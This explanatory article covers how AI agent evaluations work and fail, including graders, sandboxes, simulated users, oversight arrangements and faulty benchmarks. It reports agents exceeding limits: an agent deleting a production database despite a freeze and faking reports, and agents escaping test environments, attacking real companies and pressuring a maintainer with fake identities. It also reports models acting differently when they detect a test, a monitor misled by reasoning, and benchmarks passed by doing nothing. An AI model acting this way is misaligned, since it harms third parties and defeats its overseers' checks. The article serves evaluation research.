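# Evaluating autonomous AI agents that do risky work alongside people

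## What an agent evaluation measures, and what people's reliance adds

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to do things like read files, query databases, write to customers or move money. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and research, usually with a person who approves some of the actions, watches the work or reviews the result. An agent evaluation gives the agent tasks, lets it act and scores what happened. A developer may only want to learn whether a new version is better than the last. A company about to let an agent handle its customers' bookings has harder questions to answer: what the agent gets wrong, how bad its worst mistakes are, and whether anyone would notice them in time.

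### The parts of an evaluation

In this invented example, where all figures are illustrative, an airline's AI booking agent changes flights and issues refunds, and a clerk approves some of its actions.

The *task* is a request together with a standard of success. A passenger wants to move from Friday evening's flight to Saturday morning's. She also wants €160 back (€80 for a seat and €80 for a bag, both of which the new fare includes) and a corrected invoice for her employer. The task also includes the airline's rules. The agent must check the passenger's identity before it changes anything, and a clerk must approve refunds totaling more than €100 on one booking.

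The *environment* is the set of real, copied or simulated systems that the agent acts on during the test. For the booking agent, it consists of a copy of the reservation database filled with made-up passengers, a payment service that moves no money, and a second language model that plays the passenger. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, notes that tests of conversational agents often need a second model to play the user.

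The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. When the model produces a tool call, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the conversation and returns the conversation to the model. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit, in this case 15 calls. The scaffold also contains the approval prompt, which holds any single payment above €100 until the clerk agrees. Anyone who tests "an agent" therefore tests a model and a scaffold together. The scaffold and the design of the test can greatly affect the score. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. The same model scored 95% after the company repaired faulty grading and unclear tasks and switched to a less restrictive scaffold.

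A *run* is one attempt at the task, and its *trajectory* is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. In this run, the agent checks the passenger's identity, opens the booking, reads the fare rules, searches Saturday's flights and moves her to the 9:40. It refunds €80 for the seat, then €80 for the bag. Neither refund exceeds €100, so the approval prompt never appears. The agent uses its remaining eight calls to search for the employer's billing address and reaches the run's limit without sending an invoice.

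A *grader* turns the run into a score. It may be a program, a model or a person. The simplest choice for this task is a program that compares the final database with the correct one. Two of the three requests match, so an all-or-nothing grader gives 0 and one that awards partial credit gives 0.67. The *reported score* averages such results over, say, 50 tasks with four runs each, and comes out at 71%, which doesn't show the two €80 payments.

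### Why an answer is easier to grade

To grade an answer to a question, a grader needs the question, the response and a rule for comparing them. An agent's work is harder to grade, first because many routes can lead to a good result. The booking agent can read the fare rules before or after it searches for flights. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls fail valid approaches that nobody had foreseen. The end state can also be unexpected. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. The engineers consider its solution better for the customer than the expected one, though an airline might disagree.

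An agent also changes the systems it works in. Its closing message is weak evidence of what it did, since the agent can report a booking when the database holds no reservation. Unrequested changes are easier to miss. An agent may make the reservation but also issue a duplicate ticket or delete a record, and a grader that checks only the requested items will pass that run.

An agent's results also depend on chance. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, reported in an early protocol that success can vary widely across repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. This happened even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model always pick the most likely next word. Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks,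 at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Consistency matters for customer-facing agents, and pass^k measures it as the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k runs.

Errors also compound, because each step builds on the result of the last. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. After 20 interactions, even the frontier models of that spring had corrupted an average of a quarter of the document's content. The errors were sparse but severe, rather than a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction, which would have produced the same total. They accumulated without any visible failure, which is a problem for anyone who tests an agent on short tasks and then assigns it long ones.

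### Performance, correctness and safe conduct

A single score combines performance, correctness and safe conduct, which a company would want to know separately. Performance is how much work the agent gets done and how much time and money it uses. Correctness is whether the result is right. Safe conduct is whether the agent avoided forbidden or irreversible actions along the way.

The booking agent's run rates differently on performance, correctness and conduct. Its performance is middling, as it completed two of three requests in three minutes, for €0.40 in model fees. It does well on correctness because the passenger is on the right flight and received exactly what the airline owed her. It fails on conduct because it paid out €160 without a clerk seeing it, and the rule requires a clerk's approval for more than €100 per booking. The model may have split the refund to avoid the approval prompt,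 or it may simply have dealt with the seat and then the bag. Either way, the airline lost its check on the payment, partly because the scaffold checks each payment separately.

Safe conduct alone is a poor goal, however, because an agent can follow every rule by asking the clerk about everything and then doing nothing, which doesn't help any passengers. Practitioners seem to arrive at a similar division between safety and usefulness on their own. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its agent's tests around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well.

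Rabanser and colleagues leave conduct out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise look excellent. They score safety separately, based on how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. Their work also shows that evaluators need to define the boundary between conduct and correctness before testing begins. The most common safety violation on their customer-service benchmark was wrong charges and refunds, most of which an accountant would class as errors of correctness. If the booking agent refunds €190 instead of €160, the result is wrong. It is also a conduct violation if the rules forbid paying out more than the passenger is owed.

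### How people take part

What a wrong refund costs depends on who sees it, and when. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the role that remains for the user:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point.
- A consultant gives direction while the agent leads.
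- An approver steps in when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the logs and press an off-switch.

The essay treats the choice among these roles as a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow job.

For risky work, it helps to ask when a person can stop an error. Suppose the booking agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets the refund wrong in 2% of them. The figures in the table are again illustrative.

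| Arrangement | The clerk's part | The 20 wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Sees every refund before the money moves | Stops 15; 5 go out |
| Watching and interrupting | Follows the work live and can halt it | Stops the 5 she spots in time; 15 go out |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reads the log the next morning | All 20 go out; she finds 15 and asks for corrections |
| No involvement | None | All 20 go out; some underpaid passengers complain |

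The agent is equally error-prone in every row. The labour saved may justify five wrong refunds a day but not twenty. But approvals reduce that saving, since at 30 seconds each, 1,000 requests take the clerk more than eight hours. The kind of error matters as much as the number. A clerk who reviews the log the next day can correct an overpayment, but she cannot restore a seat that the agent cancelled on a flight that has since filled up, so for that error reviewing afterwards is little better than no involvement.

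Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This is right, but it relies on a person to catch the assistant's mistakes, and people get bored. The *Levels of Autonomy* essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver's role. Evaluations should therefore measure the catch rate, the share of wrong actions a reviewer stops, rather than assume it.

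People also supervise an agent differently once they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, including users of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users moved towards approving actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A test in which a person approves every step may therefore reflect little of how people use an agent after the first weeks.

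### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, began building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit lets users create software by describing it in plain language. For a week he was delighted with the results. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) quotes his posts from that week, in which he said that he had a prototype within hours and did not mind $607.70 in extra charges. Then he reported that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Soon afterwards it deleted the production database, which held the live records, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

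SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, after over 100 hours of work, and counts eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Lemkin is the source for most of this, though Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation, that it had panicked at empty query results, deserves little weight because a model generated it after the event in reply to a question, and the same agent had been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

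Suppose Lemkin made 500 requests in those days and the agent handled 490 of them well, a success rate of 98%. The deletion lowers that rate by a fifth of a percentage point, as much as a misplaced button does. Rabanser and colleagues, who cite the case, object to mean success rates because they do not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file, or an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails at random. The 98% might also be too high, because anyone who grades by what the agent reports would count failures hidden by fake data and fake reports as successes. Violating the freeze does not lower the rate at all, since code that an agent writes in defiance of a freeze can still be good code.

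The fault also lies with how the system was set up. SaaStr says the biggest issue was that development and production shared one database, so the agent could destroy live records whenever it worked on the app. The agent was supposed to get Lemkin's permission, but that rule existed only in a conversation, and the software could run commands without his approval. One of his posts, quoted by The Register, suggests that he discovered the loss when he returned for a new session. He was in effect reviewing that deletion after it happened, whatever arrangement he thought he had.

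According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the development database's structure still reach production when the user publishes the app, but only after Replit flags any that could remove data and the user approves them. A benchmark that scores finished apps could give the same score before and after this fix.

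The same gap appeared at another company. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds, which leaves a person supervising the agent very little time to interrupt it.

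## Test environments in which risky actions can be taken safely

An evaluator can find out whether the booking agent would refund €5,000 to the wrong card only if the agent can make the payment. On the airline's live systems, that test could cost €5,000. Removing the refund tool makes the test harmless, but a clean result is then no evidence about how the agent handles refunds. Similarly, an agent can leak confidential data only if it has data to leak and somewhere to send it. The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes tested for such leaks in a joint study.

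Evaluators test risky actions safely by changing what the agent's tools connect to. The tools can connect to the real system through a safeguard, to a working copy of that system, to an isolated computer, or to a language model that simulates the system's responses.

### Live systems with a monitor

In a live test, the agent works on real websites and accounts, and a monitor checks each action before it happens. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor of this kind, built for the open-source agent AutoGPT. A filter let through any output that touched neither the internet nor the file system. The language model GPT-3.5 scored the rest for safety from 0 to 100, and a low score stopped the run.

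The researchers needed unsafe behaviour to test the monitor, but AutoGPT had produced very little. It had generated 1,965 outputs in 422 attempts at 29 tasks, and a random sample of 100 contained nothing unsafe. So the researchers wrote 57 bad outputs, 30 unsafe and 27 merely off-task, and replaced 30% of the real outputs with copies of these. The monitor flagged 98.3% of the planted outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct.

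Given the 30% share, the 82.1% means that the monitor raised a false alarm on about 9% of harmless outputs. If such alarms were independent, the monitor would stop roughly three out of four harmless runs of 15 calls, the booking agent's limit. The 98.3% covers only the kinds of harm that the researchers thought to write down. A current model would probably do better on both measures, but any monitor that stops runs also prevents the evaluator from seeing what the agent would have done next. If the monitor stops a run when the agent tries to refund €5,000, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent would have noticed the mistake at the next step.

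Live tests can reveal problems that nobody would think to simulate, such as a website that changed overnight or a stranger who tries to mislead the agent. They cost real money and need someone to read the alarms. METR's early protocol also lists legal and ethical restrictions among the obstacles to realistic tasks. Live tests are hard to repeat, because a flight with free seats on Monday may be full on Tuesday, when the evaluator wants to test the next version of the agent. For the airline, live testing makes most sense for searches and for bookings it can cancel for free.

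### Copies and isolated machines

Testing on a copy of a real system, such as the booking agent's reservation database, avoids most of these problems. In WebArena, a 2023 benchmark for agents that use a web browser, evaluators host their own versions of a shop, a forum and several other sites. Because the software in a copy actually runs, a deletion removes data and a refund creates the same entries it would in production. The evaluator can restore the same starting state before every run and compare the database before and after to find changes that nobody requested.

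Most of the work is building the copy and keeping it up to date. If the airline changes its baggage fees and nobody updates the copy, the grader will mark correct refunds as wrong.

A copy of a real system is least realistic where the original interacts with other people and services. The copied reservation system has no other customers, so a seat that the agent gives up is still free ten minutes later, and the payment service never times out. An agent that cancels a passenger's old seat before securing a new one causes no problem in the copy but can strand the passenger on a busy Friday. The evaluator can script a rival buyer or a failed payment, but only if someone thinks of it. Made-up data can also leave out difficulties found in real data. If all 300 invented passengers have different names, the test can't show whether the agent would confuse two people with the same name.

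Agents that write code or run commands also need an isolated machine. This is usually a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which the evaluator deletes after the run. The agent can wipe the virtual machine's disk without destroying anything the evaluator needs. RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, uses virtual machines.

Test environments are hard to isolate from the network because many real jobs involve downloading software or looking something up online, which a sealed machine doesn't allow. Once the evaluator opens a connection, the machine is only as isolated as the rules on that connection make it. Models can also break out of an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had escaped an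 isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### Tools whose replies a model invents

The easiest environment to build has no real system behind the tools. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this method for safety tests. The evaluator writes a description of each tool, including the inputs it takes and the results it returns. When the agent calls a tool, a second language model reads the description and the history of the run and writes a plausible reply. Another model then grades the run for harm. An evaluator can test bank transfers or door locks this way in an afternoon, without access to real ones. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures found with ToolEmu would also be failures in the real world.

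One reason to expect false findings is that the emulator's invented replies can contradict each other. It may return a fare of €240 in the third call and €210 for the same flight in the ninth. If the agent calculates a refund from the first figure, a grader may mark it wrong, and there is no database to show which fare is correct.

The method remains useful for experiments that nobody should run on a live system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one in which the company trained a model on 80 flawed training environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic then put the model in simulated scenarios where another language model produced every tool reply. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations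 went as far. This is decent evidence about what an agent is willing to attempt, but weaker evidence about how often it would do so elsewhere, because its behavior depends on which temptations the emulator produces.

### Simulated users

A second model plays the booking agent's passenger, so human testers don't have to hold the 200 conversations needed to test each new version of the agent. The model works from a short brief that describes who the passenger is, what she wants and when she should give up.

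The model playing the passenger also makes mistakes. If the brief specifies Saturday morning but the simulated passenger asks for Sunday, an agent that books Sunday as requested will fail, because the grader compares the database with the brief. The simulated passenger may also give the wrong booking code, accept an offer she was instructed to refuse, or end the conversation before the agent has sent the invoice. Other mistakes help the agent. For example, if the passenger explains everything in her first message, the agent doesn't have to ask the questions that the task was supposed to test.

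In an illustrative case, 140 of the 200 runs pass, a score of 70%. An evaluator reads the failures and excludes 12 in which the passenger departed from her brief, which raises the score to 140 out of 188, or 74%. Reading only the failures can only raise the score, so the evaluator also reads the passes. She excludes eight in which the passenger gave away something that the agent should have asked for, which brings the score to 132 out of 180, or 73%.

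A difference of three or four points can decide which of two agents the airline buys. Repeating spoiled runs is better than dropping them, because long and difficult conversations are probably spoiled more often, and dropping them makes the test easier. The evaluator should also use the same user model for both agents. Otherwise, a change in the simulated passengers can affect an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

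### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026 two evaluators discovered that agents they were testing had acted against real people and companies. Both evaluators were running cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. Both had switched off the filters that block such behaviour in public products, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

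Anthropic began to review its past evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents and involved three organisations. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that had built the environment knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

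In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity.

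A test environment should give an agent a working way to abort its task. In a January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented this. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and broke into a third party's machine. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added this case to the three already reported, after finding it in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

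The other evaluator was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so no agent had escaped.

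Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. A single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left public messages offering cooperation and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run can lead to others in this way because an evaluator can't restore the internet between runs as they could a copied database.

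The two set-ups had similar weaknesses. Agents could reach the internet, nobody was monitoring them for out-of-scope actions in real time, and no prompt clearly told them what was off limits. Some tasks were also impossible, or appeared so. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so bad set-up does not fully explain it. METR (2026), by contrast, said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

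### Models that recognise a test

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that its models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. A model's beliefs about its surroundings are hard to establish, and they affect nearly every environment in this section.

The usual worry is that an agent recognises a test and behaves better than it would at work. In a 2026 evaluation of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to do so. Models may not do this unprompted, but some do. According to an Anthropic figure cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview considered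 that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Such tests may therefore make a model look somewhat safer than it is.

Recognizing a simulation can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt the July situation as a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors.

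The models were right, since another model had written the people's messages, and Anthropic suspects that this was noticeable. So we can't tell from these figures what the newer models would do to a real company. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

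A more informative method is to replay a run from the moment of decision and change one clue. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system without changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the prompt cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have responded to whether it had permission and hardly at all to whether the target was real. Mythos 5 was harder to deter, and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

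The airline can apply the idea with little effort by running the same refund tasks twice, once with customers called "Test Passenger 17" and once with ordinary names and a plausible booking history. If the agent skips the clerk's approval more often in one version, the score depends on how realistic the test looks, and the airline should distrust it.

### What the evaluators changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It resumed them under rules that it now asks all partners to follow when they test such models without the usual filters. By default, the test machine can connect only to the model, not to the internet, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation. The evaluator also has the model try to find a way out of the test environment under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirms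 that the task can be solved. Prompts must state what is out of scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a description of the environment. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The description in the July prompts was false, and a model that notices this may start to doubt everything else it sees.

AISI is adding finer network controls to its cybersecurity exercises and now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. It is also adding checks that the intended route to a solution works, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. Its general security monitoring had raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action.

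Monitors can miss harmful actions, as Anthropic found when it tried several on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Anthropic says the blocking monitors it built after July catch this behaviour reliably, though it built them knowing what had happened. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's incident, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not described it in its reasoning. An evaluator should therefore run such a monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning, and have a person review any run it flags either time.

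## Checking the final result

An outcome grader scores the end result of an agent's run, such as a changed database, a piece of code or an answer. It ignores the trajectory, so the score depends entirely on the final check. Since 2025, researchers have found serious faults in the checks used by some widely quoted benchmarks.

### Tests, answers and databases

Evaluators usually check code with unit tests, short programs that run part of the software and check that it behaves correctly. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, takes its problems from faults that the developers of open-source projects have already fixed. The agent receives a description of the fault and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes with two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass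 once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the agent broke anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and its code must pass all of them.

A grader can also use fuzz testing, which feeds random inputs to the agent's program and to a correct one and compares the outputs. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its inputs but never the inputs' shape or memory layout. Zhu, Jin and colleagues calculated in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that KernelBench therefore overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

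For questions with a short answer, the grader compares text. If it requires an exact match, it rejects "80 euros" when the stored answer is "€80". If it searches the reply for the stored answer, it accepts more wordings but also more mistakes. A search for "80" accepts "€180", and a search for "refundable" accepts "not refundable". An agent that isn't sure can also pass a search by listing every possible answer.

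When an agent changes records, the grader can compare the final database with a target state. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes how τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench, does this. Each task includes reference actions, the changes a correct agent would make. The grader resets the database, carries out the reference actions and compares the result with the database the agent left.

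### One refund, row by row

Suppose a passenger paid €80 for a bag that her new fare includes, and wants the money back on her card. The only reference action is an €80 refund to that card. The evaluator restores the copied database, carries out the refund and saves the result as the target, then restores the database again and lets the agent work. The comparison leaves out timestamps and transaction numbers, which differ between any two runs, but everything else has to match. The table shows four example runs.

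| Record | Target | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on the booking | One of €80 | One of €80 | Two of €80 | One of €80 | One of €80 |
| Paid to | Card | Card | Card | Card | Travel credit |
| Her flight and seat | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Other bookings | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | One cancelled | Unchanged |
| Score | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

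A grader that checked only for an €80 refund to the card would also pass runs B and C. Comparing the whole database catches the duplicate payment and the cancelled booking, and takes almost no extra work.

Run D is harder to judge. If the airline's rules allow travel credit and the passenger agreed to it, the agent did nothing wrong and the target is too narrow. The evaluator can add a second acceptable state, or rewrite the passenger's brief so that she insists on a refund to her card. But the evaluator has to anticipate this problem or notice it when reading the failures.

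The comparison also can't show whether the agent checked the passenger's identity before it paid, because a run that skips the check can leave the database in the same state.

### The agent that does nothing

If the bag fee is not refundable, the agent should explain this and refuse, so the database's target state is the same as its starting state. An agent that crashes before its first step also leaves the database unchanged, so it also gets full marks.

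Zhu and colleagues found this fault in τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. They ran an agent that returned empty responses, and it scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. For another 2% of the airline tasks, the benchmark searched the agent's reply for text from the database, so an agent could pass by reciting the whole database.

The later version of the benchmark has the same fault. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and found 24, all airline tasks, whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. A grader can still check whether the agent gave the customer certain information, but 23 of the 24 tasks require none, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

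The evaluator should keep these tasks, since refusing a refund is part of the booking agent's job, but pair each one with a near-identical task in which the refund is due, and give credit only if the agent gets both right. Neither an agent that never acts nor one that refunds everyone would then get credit. The evaluator should also publish the do-nothing agent's score beside the real agents' scores, because 45% is much less impressive when doing nothing scores 38%.

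### Two conditions for a valid score

Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist around two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the score is positive if and only if the agent did the task. Each condition can fail in either direction, so there are four kinds of fault. The booking examples are invented, and the published examples come from Zhu and colleagues.

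| Fault | In the booking test | In a published benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can succeed without the ability | Doing nothing counts as a refusal | A do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks |
| A capable agent can't succeed | The copied payment service rejects every card | Limits on requests to WebArena's sites blocked some tasks |
| The grader passes wrong work | It overlooks a duplicate refund | KernelBench overstated correct code by about 31 points |
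| The grader fails correct work | The target uses last year's bag fee | Changed websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which cost one agent 28 points |

The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden information from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command can appear there without running. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5%.

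### What the audits found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. In February 2026, it published an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and at least 59.4% of the 138 still had material faults in the tests or the description.

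In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests import a function by the exact name `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check that three are fixed.

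The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so about 82 of the 500 were found faulty. If the rest were sound, an agent that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

Faulty tests can also raise scores. If a test requires a name that nobody told the agent, the agent has to guess it or remember it from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning drew on its knowledge of the project's later release notes. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce original fixes or problem details.

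Because OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, the audit provides little evidence about tests that let wrong code through. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect code. Correcting such errors would change 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It retracted that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher then made the final judgements, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%).

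The engineers and the AI-assisted review disagreed most about tests that were too weak. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Weak tests are probably easier to overlook because they produce a pass, and people tend to investigate failures. OpenAI has an interest in the results because these benchmarks rank its own models, but it published specific examples from the first audit that anyone can check.

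Customer-service benchmarks have similar problems. Liu reports that one release of τ²-bench changed the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers to such tasks, reports that a manual review of all 580 tasks before release led to corrections in 101, even though the tasks had already been verified by other means.

Correcting errors in a benchmark can change agents' scores substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates before and after corrections to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. On one programming task, the average pass rate across all agents rose from 5% to 80%. On another, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the grader had been accepting bad outputs after a broken environment left it with no correct result to compare them with.

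### Errors in the grading software

A benchmark with sound tasks and correct targets can still produce wrong scores if the software around the grader fails. Liu found such errors on the public leaderboard that accompanies *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), or HAL. The leaderboard gives scores for τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower, which suggests that a company should pay for a specialised agent.

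The gap came from how conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general scaffold often sent a last message and quit, so the customer never replied, the grader never ran, and the software recorded a zero. The software graded only 51% of the general scaffold's runs, compared with 98% of the specialised scaffold's.

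Liu graded the missing runs from saved records, without rerunning any agents. The general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two scaffolds tied. Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database alone, so it may partly reflect the do-nothing fault. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. But each of the 23 runs behind that rise contained the required change, so the leaderboard had counted solved tasks as failures.

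Another error occurred when the grader carried out the reference actions: the software added them to the list of actions the agent had taken. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct sequence. Anyone who studied those records to see how the agent worked would have seen the grader's actions instead.

Even a correct fix to the grading can change a ranking. After τ²-bench improved its grading of banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth on the same saved runs. A faulty re-grading command for telecom tasks cut four scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings about their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, though by early November they had not corrected the archived numbers.

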